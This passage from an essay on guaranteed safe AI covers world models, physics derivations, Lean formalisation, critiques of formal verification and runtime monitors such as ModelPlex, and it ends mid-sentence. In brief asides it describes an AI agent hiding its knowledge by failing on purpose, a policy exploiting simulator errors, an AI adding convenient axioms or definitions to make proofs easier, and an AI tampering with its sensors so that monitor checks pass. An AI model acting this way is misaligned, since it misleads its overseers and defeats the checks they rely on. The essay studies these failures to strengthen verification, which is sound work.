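The braking proofs for the cart and the cars all assume that the brakes slow the vehicle by at least *b*. A level 4 model would replace this assumption with a proof. The proof would start from the laws that govern atoms, work up through the friction in the brakes and the heat it produces, and end with a range of stopping distances that includes every distance the physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "very ambitious", and nobody seems to have carried it out for a whole machine. The approach requires correct starting laws, a proof connecting each scale to the next, and enough computing power to find and check those proofs.

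### A sound abstraction with two states

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction in a footnote. Suppose a detailed model has a rule *f* for what happens next, and a simpler model has its own rule *g*. A relation *a* links each detailed state to the simpler states that describe it. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

Each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes one step, and then the result is described in the simpler terms. On the right, the starting state is described in the simpler terms, and then the simpler model takes one step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side must include everything on the left.

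The rules in the footnote return probabilities, but a list of possible moves is enough to show how the definition works. Suppose the cabinet of electronics, whose parts fail above 60 degrees, has four detailed states:

| State now | Possible states a minute later |
|---|---|
| Cool (below 30 degrees) | Cool or Warm |
| Warm (30 to 45 degrees) | Cool or Warm |
| Hot (45 to 60 degrees) | Warm or Damaged |
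| Damaged (has exceeded 60 degrees) | Damaged |

An engineer merges Cool and Warm into one state, Low, and Hot and Damaged into another, High. Low can lead only to Low. High can lead to High, or to Low if a hot cabinet cools down. In this model, a cabinet that starts Low stays Low, so the verifier concludes that a cool cabinet never becomes damaged.

The conclusion holds for the detailed system because every detailed step has a matching simple step. If the detailed system had a route from Cool to Damaged, the engineer could replace each state on it with its group and get a route from Low to High. The simple model has no such route, so the detailed system has no route from Cool to Damaged. This argument works for routes of any length, and for a billion detailed states as well as for four.

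A different grouping is just as sound but much less useful. Suppose the engineer groups Cool, Warm and Hot as Working and leaves Damaged on its own as Broken. Working can now lead to Broken, because Hot can lead to Damaged. Since the simple model no longer distinguishes a cool cabinet from a hot one, the verifier warns that a cool cabinet might break within a minute. This is a false alarm, because a cool cabinet in the table never even becomes hot.

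Reversing the inclusion is far more dangerous. Suppose a clogged filter means that Warm can also lead to Hot. A sound model with Low and High must now let Low lead to High. An engineer might instead use a model in which Low always stays Low and High always stays High. The real cabinet can make every move in this model, so the model may look realistic. But it leaves out the move from Warm to Hot, so a verifier using it would "prove" that a cool cabinet is safe when it could be damaged in three minutes.

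A sound abstraction preserves claims about every possible course of events, such as "the cabinet never breaks" or "with the spare fan on, the cabinet always returns to Low within ten minutes". Claims that something *can* happen may fail in the detailed system, because the simple model allows moves that some detailed states cannot make. For example, in the original model with Low and High, a High cabinet can always return to Low, which is false for a damaged cabinet because it stays damaged.

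This affects how engineers should state a recovery requirement. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller may run only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. If the engineers use a sound abstraction, they need to prove that the backup always succeeds. Proving that some way back to safety exists in the abstraction would not be enough.

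Engineers can also stack sound abstractions. If a model of friction allows for everything the atoms can do, and a braking model allows for everything the friction model allows, then the braking model allows for everything the atoms can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building level 4 models this way, much as scientists describe fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles, but each layer may add false alarms.

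### Known physics under everyday conditions

A model proved from fundamental physics is only as reliable as the physics it starts from. Physicists know that their fundamental theories are incomplete, since they have no agreed theory of quantum gravity and don't know what dark matter is. But Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that they already know all the laws underlying everyday life. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak.

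Carroll's argument depends on the fact that a modern quantum field theory comes with a range of energies in which it should apply. Unknown physics at much higher energies can affect events within that range only in limited ways, such as by changing constants that physicists have already measured. Once experiments have confirmed the theory in that range, physicists can expect it to hold there even in untested situations. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, does not indicate where it stops working. It might have failed for very weak forces or fast objects, and astronomers had to discover from Mercury's orbit that it fails where gravity is strong.

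If an undiscovered particle can push on an electron, then colliding electrons with their antiparticles can also create it, a relationship physicists call crossing symmetry. Experiments have looked for such particles, and Carroll concludes that any they have missed must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter in everyday life.

He calls this good reason for belief, not proof. His argument assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, and that distant events don't influence each other directly. Physicists expect any theory with these properties to look like a quantum field theory at low energies, but the physicist Steven Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody had proved it rigorously. A level 4 proof would therefore have to take the Core Theory as a premise, which seems very safe for a warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the safety specification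 require that the AI system not take the world outside the range in which the known laws are accurate.

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions whether large things always depend on small ones. People learned this idea from objects such as cloth, which consists of threads, and then found that it also worked for atoms. The paper argues that it may not work at the far smaller scales that quantum field theory describes. This doubt is reasonable, but engineers could avoid much of it by starting from atoms and electrons, whose behaviour physicists can test directly.

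A verifier needs both the right laws and a derivation of useful results from them. In an online debate in 2024, one participant argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. Another replied that the known laws would give the right freezing point with unlimited computing power. Both could be right, and Carroll would probably agree with both, since he says that understanding particles does little to explain psychology or economics.

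### From colliding balls to moving fluids

In his list of problems for twentieth-century mathematics, David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", such as fluids. In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) completed such a derivation for a simple gas. They start with *N* hard balls of diameter *ε* in a box one unit wide, where a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. The balls start with random positions and velocities, move in straight lines, and bounce off each other according to Newton's laws.

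In three dimensions, the derivation has two stages:

1. The number of balls grows without limit while their diameter shrinks, so that *α* = *Nε*² stays fixed. This number measures how often a ball collides. In the limit, the density of balls at each position and velocity follows the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas statistically and no longer tracks individual balls.
2. Then *α* also grows without limit, so that collisions become very frequent. The Boltzmann equation now leads to standard equations for fluids. Deng and colleagues derive the Euler equations for a gas without friction, and a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, for small disturbances in a gas near equilibrium.

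Other mathematicians had already worked out the second stage. The first had not progressed since 1975, when Oscar Lanford completed it for very short times only. Those times were too short for the second stage, which requires the Boltzmann equation to hold for longer and longer as collisions become more frequent. Deng and colleagues proved that the equation holds for as long as it has a well-behaved solution.

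*On particles and waves* (2026) credits them with settling Hilbert's question for a thin gas of hard balls. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) calls the work on the Boltzmann equation a crucial advance, but notes that the fluid results assume smooth solutions, which excludes shock waves. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the derivation produces "a rescaled gas" and not a true fluid. That describes its scope fairly, because the total volume of the balls is proportional to *Nε*³. If *Nε*² stays fixed while *ε* shrinks, the balls fill a smaller and smaller share of the box, whereas the molecules in a glass of water are almost touching.

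The result is also a limit, while a verifier needs an error bound. A limit guarantees that the error becomes arbitrarily small once the number of particles, *N*, is large enough, but not that a real gas has enough particles. For example, an error of 10³⁰/*N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows, but it would still be 40,000 for a cubic metre of air, which has about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules.

Deng and colleagues do give a rate for the first stage. The error is at most *ε*^θ, where θ is a positive constant whose value they leave unspecified. This holds if *ε* is small enough and

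max(1, *α*) × max(1, *A*) × max(1, *t*) ≪ √(log |log *ε*|)

Here *t* is the time covered, *A* limits the gas's density and how sharply it varies at the start, and ≪ means "much smaller than". For a box of air 1 metre wide, *ε* is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and *α* is about 3.4 million. The right side is about 1.75, so the condition would require 3.4 million to be much smaller than 1.75. Even to raise the right side to 10, *ε* would need more than 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point.

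Deng and colleagues write that this condition seems hard to improve with their methods. The condition does not weaken what they set out to prove, that the fluid equations follow from Newton's laws in a certain limit. But an engineer still has to rely on experiments to justify using those equations for the air in a real room.

The random starting positions matter too, because in some extremely unlikely arrangements every ball heads for the same corner of the box and the fluid equations give the wrong answer. The theorem therefore concludes only that the equations hold with a probability approaching 1. The footnote's definition requires the inclusion to hold from every detailed state, so the fluid equations are not a sound abstraction of Newton's laws alone. They also need a premise about how the balls start out, which the laws of motion do not supply.

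Other derivations do come with a usable bound. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, studied particles that each respond to the average force from all the others. The Vlasov equation replaces these particles with a smooth distribution. If the real particles start at a distance *D* from that distribution, measured by how far one would have to move them to match it, then after time *t* the distance is at most

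*e*^(*Ct*) × *D*, with *C* = 2 × max(1, *L*)

where *L* measures how sharply the force changes from place to place. A verifier could put numbers into this formula and surround the smooth prediction with a margin. But the margin grows quickly. If *L* is 1 and *D* is one billionth, the bound reaches about 0.5 by *t* = 10. The derivation also covers only forces that change smoothly. Gravity and electric forces grow without limit as two particles approach each other, and Miller describes the same derivation for those forces as a celebrated open problem.

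### Physics in a proof checker

A level 4 model needs all of these derivations in a form that a computer can check. Such work is now most active in Lean, the proof language that Pan and colleagues used for their puzzle game. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) uses an example to show what Lean leaves unchecked. A physicist might define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, define its kinetic energy as ½*mv*², and prove that this energy is never negative. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions express the intended physics and whether that physics describes the real system.

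Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems in September 2026. The main physics library, Physlib, is much smaller. It covers basic topics such as electromagnetism, along with parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Its maintainers carefully review everything in the core library. They keep a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, for large contributions, including AI-generated ones, that they review only lightly.

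Formalisation has already caught mistakes. It showed that a widely cited 2006 paper's condition for the stability of a model with two kinds of Higgs field missed some edge cases. After a gap was found in the original proof of an important theorem about quantum information, another project checked a corrected proof in Lean and found some further small imprecisions. Errors like these could pass unnoticed from one layer of a level 4 model to the next.

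Under Physlib's rules, the library must not be tied to any single set of axioms for physics, so contributors can start from whichever equations suit their problem and prove what follows. *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduces a separate library, also called PhysLib, which starts from units of measurement because physics rests on rules learned from experiments. Engineering models are beginning to appear as well. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) cites earlier formal work on chemical reactors and control theory.

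This freedom makes the libraries more useful to physicists, but most of the links a level 4 model needs are missing as a result. A theorem that starts from a circuit's equations, for example, depends on those equations being correct. Krippendorf and colleagues expect people to connect such results later, either by deriving the equations from a deeper theory or by proving that a deeper model satisfies the same assumptions. Until someone does that for the circuit, experts have to judge its equations, as they would at level 3.

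The bottom of the stack is even less complete. One team used AI coding assistants to construct a "free" quantum field in Lean and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. This is substantial mathematics, but particles in a free field never affect each other, unlike those in the Core Theory, so a free field cannot describe an atom, let alone a brake.

### Computing power and the starting state

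Dalrymple and colleagues expect the "immense computational complexity" of level 4 models to be one of the main challenges. A full quantum description of *n* two-state particles can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can therefore calculate what a brake will do directly from its particles, so engineers need simpler models at every scale, with a proof for each.

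*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers a critic who used biology to show how far away such models are. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with about 2 billion atoms. They tracked its chemical reactions rather than every atom. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them much larger, and the effects of a new virus or drug may take years to appear.

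A simulation also needs data on the initial state of whatever it simulates. The critic pointed out that in 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about one millionth the size of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain in the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded that perfect laws of physics are not enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws alone.

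One proposal is to estimate facts such as the starting state from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty. A model that returns sets of outcomes can work without the exact starting state, but only if small uncertainties stay small. In air, a molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions and is less than half a nanometre wide, so each collision multiplies a tiny error in its direction by a few hundred. After about five collisions, in less than a billionth of a second, an error of one part in a trillion leaves the direction completely uncertain. A model that tracked individual molecules and allowed for this uncertainty would soon have to include almost every outcome.

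The air pressure in the cart's tyres is much easier to predict because it averages over an enormous number of molecules. This is probably why *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for well-understood systems that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It describes the approach as less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people whose choices do not average out.

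Measurements can also replace some of the missing derivations. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, planned to write an explanation of how physics and experimental data together produce the models engineers use (Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*). For example, an engineer can measure a tyre's grip in an afternoon, while deriving it from the atoms in rubber and concrete might take decades. But a braking model that uses the measurement depends on an experiment where a level 4 model would have a proof.

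### Ruling out a virus without simulating a body

The critic argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that safety does not require that precision. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so the article proposes modelling whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell surface with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone.

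If this worked, it would be a sound overapproximation, because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous, whatever happens afterwards. By the article's own account, this would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells to work. These rejections would be false alarms, like the warning about the cool cabinet.

Simulating a small patch around each pair of viral and human surface proteins would involve far fewer atoms than simulating the whole body. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, which gives 30,000 pairs. If each patch is a sphere with a radius of 100 nanometres and is mostly water, it holds about 400 million atoms, so all the patches together would contain about 10¹³ atoms. A human body contains nearly 10²⁸. This refutes the claim that a safety guarantee needs a simulation of the whole body.

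The article does not show that anyone can produce the guarantee. Simulations that follow every atom usually advance about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step, so simulating one second in a single patch would take about 10¹⁵ steps. Each simulation also shows only one course of events, while a proof would have to cover every way the molecules might move. The article says that the proposal is "too hard for current capabilities in various ways".

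The argument also rests on premises that biologists would have to establish by experiment, however fast computers become. It is sound only if every route into a cell depends on a single pair of proteins and the list of surface proteins is complete. If three proteins had to act together, a check of every pair could miss the danger. Surface proteins also vary between people, so the model would have to allow for variants that nobody has recorded. And a proof that a virus cannot enter human cells would not rule out other kinds of harm.

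### Cheaper proofs and correct premises

In 2024, the critic accepted that AI would probably help find proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the hardest part. The critic expected major help with the whole task to come only with superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was more hopeful, noting that AI systems' success rate on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. It expected AI assistants for writing models to follow soon.

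The difficulty of finding and writing proofs is no longer a good reason to think that level 4 is out of reach. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that builds partly on earlier work by mathematicians. OpenAI has released a new proof, also checked in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can become infinite in a finite time. Miller directed an AI system that wrote the main proofs about the Vlasov equation in about a week and finished the whole project in about a month.

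The Navier–Stokes result also shows why a correct proof about the equations is not enough to prove safety. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so if the velocity in a solution becomes infinite, the equations stopped describing the fluid at some earlier moment. A proof about the equations does not show when that happened. A safety proof that relied on them would need a separate premise that the fluid stays within the range where they work.

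Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is still weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, though it is improving. A checker can reject a bad proof immediately and let the AI system try again, but a bad definition produces no error message. An AI system may define something too narrowly, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. It may also prove an impressive-sounding theorem, such as "energy is conserved", that is true only because the definition already included it.

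Miller defined a solution of the Vlasov equation by requiring a formula to hold for every "test function" of a certain kind. But a symbol in Lean's library had changed its meaning, so the definition now required test functions so smooth that the only one left was zero everywhere. Anything then counted as a solution, so an important theorem became true but empty. Lean still accepted every proof. Miller found the mistake by reading the definition, and corrected it in twelve places.

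He also had the computer list every axiom that the final theorems depend on, and accepted only the three that Lean itself uses. This check is valuable because an AI system can make a proof much easier by adding an axiom, and anything can be proved from two axioms that contradict each other. It did not catch the faulty definition because that was not an axiom. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend stating physical assumptions as conditions of each theorem, where a reader can see them.

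A model of a machine also has more premises than a theorem in pure mathematics. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take more than 30 years of full-time work to read at 200 lines an hour. Hardly anyone needs to read them, because a computer has checked the proof and the theorem itself is one short sentence about whole numbers. For a level 4 model of the cart, experts would have to read a statement that includes the cart's materials, the possible states of the floor, the range of temperatures and the engineers' assumptions about people.

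Some of this checking can be automated. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest testing a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, such as known special cases and limits. Miller's mistake would have shown up if someone had tried to prove that at least one test function is not zero. Engineers could likewise check that the cart's model gives a longer stopping distance on ice than on dry concrete, and that a stationary cart with its motor off stays where it is. AI systems are good at writing large numbers of such tests, but engineers still have to inspect the floor to find out whether it is icy.

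## What a proof about a model says about the world

No proof can show engineers whether the warehouse floor is icy. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI draw a much broader conclusion from cases like this, and their argument has three steps:

1. A proof shows how formal objects, such as a program, a specification and a world model, relate to each other.
2. Nobody can show that a model of an open physical system matches the system. (A system is open if things outside the model can affect it.)
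3. Therefore no proof guarantees anything about a physical system.

The first step is hard to dispute. The proof that the cart stops before the shelf is about the symbols *x*, *v* and *b*, and it would be correct even if nobody had ever built a cart. Most of the debate since the 1980s has been about the second step and whether the conclusion follows.

### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people assessing the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

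In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thought that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers would have based both the program and its specification on the same model of the sky, which left out the moon. The proof would have shown only that the program matched its specification, which Smith wanted to call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He argued that logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't fill this gap, because they are also based on models.

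The philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim three years later in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that deduction cannot establish with certainty what a program running on a computer will do, because the running program is a physical cause. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". A group of researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that an absolute guarantee had never been their goal.

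In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel and concluded that Fetzer had described a limit of all applied mathematics, which is useful despite that limit. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. He thought models of a computer's surroundings and users were much worse, and that a user was far harder to model than the solar system. He also attributed many apparent program errors to situations that nobody anticipated.

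A reader then noticed that Barwise had misquoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Barwise had quoted Hoare's claim that pure deduction can reveal all the consequences of running a program, but left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that these words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either a computer's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Deduction alone can reveal all the consequences only if "environment" means the model.

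Fetzer and Smith were writing about programs. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, made the case against the models themselves. Governments were using models of groundwater to judge whether sites such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste, and modellers often described their models as "verified". Oreskes and her colleagues argued that this was impossible for several reasons:

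- Modellers never know all the inputs. They usually measure rock in small samples, but each block in a model may be metres or kilometres wide.
- Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out without anyone noticing.
- A correct prediction does not prove a model true. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.
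- An error too small to notice over the years on record may become large over the much longer life of a waste site.

They did accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that more numerous and varied observations make it more probable. The second step of the three-step argument is true if "show" means "prove", but false if it means "give strong evidence". So the argument rules out only absolute certainty, which engineers don't have about bridges either. Engineers still need to know how much confidence a proof can justify.

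### Has the problem only moved?

The online critic who in 2024 raised the difficulty of simulating a human body also discussed the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. By the critic's figures, about half of all Mars missions had failed and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

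The critic also pointed out that a proof about a machine's design does not show that the actual machine matches the design. Someone may have installed a faulty part or a hidden back door, and finding it could require taking the machine apart.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, raised a similar objection to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said. Instead of convincing him that their AI system was safe, developers would have to convince him that their world model was accurate. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

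The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related complaint about ordinary software in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that a program meets its requirements would prevent few accidents unless people also improved the requirements.

Replacing one problem with another can still be progress if the new problem is easier. With the proof from the braking model and simple code to enforce its limit, engineers can check the brakes and sensors instead of asking whether a neural network with millions of weights will ever drive the cart into a shelf. A technician can test in an afternoon whether the brakes deliver *b* and the sensors are accurate. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the new problem is to model everyone who might read the advice, which looks harder than the original problem.

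### Models that claim less

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be sound without being exact. Oreskes and colleagues were writing mainly about models that predict particular values, such as the water level in a well. A verifier can often use a much weaker model, such as one that only puts an upper bound on how fast people move.

Soundness is still a claim about every future case, so no number of observations can prove it, and a single counterexample refutes it.

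The moonrise at Thule shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose the designers had used a model in which a radar echo could come from missiles or from some source they had not listed. No pattern of echoes would then have proved that an attack was under way, so a verifier would have refused to approve any system that launched missiles on radar evidence alone. That would have been the right decision, and nobody would have needed to think of the moon. But the designers would have had to realise that their list was incomplete, and the verifier would also have refused to approve an automatic launch during a real attack.

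### One error in a million steps

A verifier can also put a number on its doubts about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in a footnote. Suppose a model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model. In the real world,

*P*(the policy meets the specification for *n* steps) ≥ (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The real system behaves as the model allows on the first step with probability at least 1 − *e*, on the first two steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and on all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If it does so on all *n* steps, the proof applies. If it doesn't, the policy may still be safe, so (1 − *e*)ⁿ is a minimum for the probability that the policy is safe.

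Take *e* to be one in a million, for a cart that makes two decisions a second and never stops working:

| Steps | Running time | Probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | at least 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | at least 0.37 |
| 63 million | 1 year | at least 4 × 10⁻²⁸ |

A model that is wrong once in a million steps therefore supports a strong guarantee for a few minutes and almost none for a year. For a 99 per cent guarantee over a year, *e* would have to be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing this by the 3/*N* bound would take about 19 billion steps without a model error, or 300 years with one cart. A company with 300 carts could do it in a year if conditions stayed the same and the carts' sensors could detect every error.

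The formula also holds only if *e* limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, which is a stricter condition than the footnote states. Suppose the model omits a fault that occurs exactly once in every million steps, at a random moment. The chance of the fault at any particular step is one in a million, but the chance of a million steps without it is zero, not the 37 per cent that the formula gives. If engineers know only the chance at each step taken separately, they have to add up the risks, which gives a minimum probability of 1 − *ne* that the model stays right for *n* steps. With the same one-in-a-million chance, that minimum is 0.999 for 1,000 steps but zero for a million.

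A bigger difficulty is that *e* depends on the policy. Suppose the model is wrong once in a million steps in the main aisles, where engineers tested it, and once in 1,000 steps in a shortcut where they didn't. If a new policy spends 1 per cent of its steps in the shortcut, the average error rate becomes

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is 11 times the old rate and lowers the minimum for a million steps from 0.37 to about 0.00002. The new policy might well take the shortcut because the model leaves out the forklifts there, just as policies trained in a simulator exploit the simulator's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise people to assume that conditions will change.

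Supporters of the approach also suggest approving a system for a limited time, then verifying it again or shutting it down. Each guarantee is stronger because it covers fewer steps, but a thousand periods of 1,000 steps still add up to a million steps. Renewal reduces the total risk only if people use it to find and correct errors in the model.

### Assumptions on paper

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every way of making AI safe. Testing, for example, relies on future cases resembling past ones. A world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

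This is a good answer to anyone who uses the objection to argue for testing alone. But writing an assumption down helps only if someone can check whether it is true, as a technician can with an assumption about brakes. Nobody can check an assumption about how every possible reader will respond to a chatbot.

The claim about other methods is too strong unless "model" includes very simple ones, such as the assumption that driving conditions will stay similar, which underlies Waymo's record.

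Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also depends on assumptions, because people listing what could go wrong may leave something out. His disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether turning such a list into a formal model adds enough to justify the work. It clearly does for a braking cart, since the model gives a distance at which to brake. The benefit is much less clear for systems whose main risks nobody can yet describe in equations.

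### If an AI system can plan, can people predict?

Some critics think the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans. Such a system must be able to predict what its actions will lead to, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

This works against the claim that prediction is impossible in principle, because chaos that ruined every forecast would also ruin the AI system's plans. It is a weaker reason to expect that defenders will have the models they need, because an AI system could plan one harmful act with a model that covers very little of the world, while a verifier's model has to cover every harmful act the specification forbids. The system can also correct its mistakes as it acts, but a certificate has to be right beforehand.

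The AI system's model might also exist only as network weights that nobody can read. The method that Richens and his colleagues proved correct can recover probabilities from an agent's choices, but it is least accurate for rare events. It also assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals the experimenter sets, and an agent could hide its knowledge by failing on purpose.

Defenders would do better to have an AI system write a new model as readable code and then test it themselves. They would need to finish before anyone used an equally capable system to cause harm. The argument does not apply to accidents, since bad predictions can cause a cart to injure someone.

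### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety proof covers a real system as long as the system behaves as the model allows, and engineers can check this during operation. André Platzer created differential dynamic logic, the language of the braking proofs. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), he concedes that renaming the ball "car" in a proof about a bouncing ball would not make any car safer. His remedy is ModelPlex, a kind of runtime monitor that engineers derive from the verified model.

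Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the method with a water tank. Suppose the tank holds up to *m* litres and now contains *x*. A controller sets the flow *f* at least once every *T* seconds, with a negative *f* draining the tank. The model allows any flow in the range

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*

With 98 litres in a 100-litre tank and a *T* of 4 seconds, the controller may add at most half a litre per second, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Between decisions, the amount of water in the model changes at exactly the rate *f*. The model tank therefore never overflows, but a real one might, because valves stick and pipes leak.

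An alarm that sounds when the water passes *m* would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex uses three other checks:

- The controller monitor checks each flow before the valves move. If the flow is outside the allowed range, the system replaces it with one that the engineers have proved safe.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. If *t* seconds have passed, the new amount should be *x* + *ft*, give or take a small allowance, and *t* should be no more than *T*. If either check fails, the system switches to a fallback action.
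- The prediction monitor checks, before the valves move, whether the tank would still be safe if the water departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

A theorem prover derives the exact conditions from the model in advance, so only simple arithmetic is left while the tank is running. This avoids mistakes people easily make by hand, such as checking a limit at the end of a step but not at the start.

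Strauss and Mitsch explain how a check extends a model's safety proof to a real system, even if nobody knows the system's exact equations. The proof covers every state that the model can reach from a safe start. If the check confirms that the model could have gone from the last measured state to the new one, the proof also covers the new state.

The proof about the tank holds only if the water behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks whether it does. One critic of guaranteed safe AI likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

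### What a monitor cannot catch in time

Suppose the engineers forgot a pipe that adds 0.2 litres per second to the tank. The controller chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second, so four seconds of inflow would bring the total to 98 + 4 × 0.7 = 100.8 litres. The model monitor detects the extra water at the next measurement, after the tank has started to overflow.

A prediction monitor with an allowance of 0.2 litres per second would have prevented the overflow by limiting the flow to 0.3. But the engineers have to choose the allowance in advance, and a pipe that added 0.6 would still make the tank overflow. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Engineers therefore still need to make a claim about the world, but a limit on the model's error is easier to support than a claim that the model is right.

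A fallback can also depend on the assumption that has just failed. Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 metres per second, and its model assumes that the brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Under that assumption it needs 1 metre to stop, so it starts braking 1 metre from the shelf. But the floor is wet, and the brakes slow the cart only half as quickly. Half a second later, the monitor detects a speed of 1.5 metres per second instead of the expected 1, and the shelf is 12.5 centimetres away. The only fallback is to brake, which the cart is already doing, and it hits the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second.

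Engineers could avoid this by having the cart test its brakes at the start of each aisle, while there is still plenty of room. That works only for faults that a test can safely reveal beforehand.

A monitor also depends on what the sensors measure. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not measure everything in the model. But no monitor can check the model against something that the model omits and the sensors do not detect, such as a worker behind a shelf. An AI system that can tamper with its sensors could make every check pass.

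Some harms happen before a fallback can prevent them. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison, the person still has them even if the system immediately switches to a safer mode. Monitors are much more useful for machines such as the tank and the cart, where errors show up quickly in measurements and there is a safe state to return to.

### A theorem about what verifiers cannot prove

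The objections so far concern the link between a model and the world. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verifiers also face a purely mathematical limit, however much computing power they have. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

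Hasan represents each case as a string *x* that contains an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow, where "policy" means a rule for acceptable behaviour. The theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

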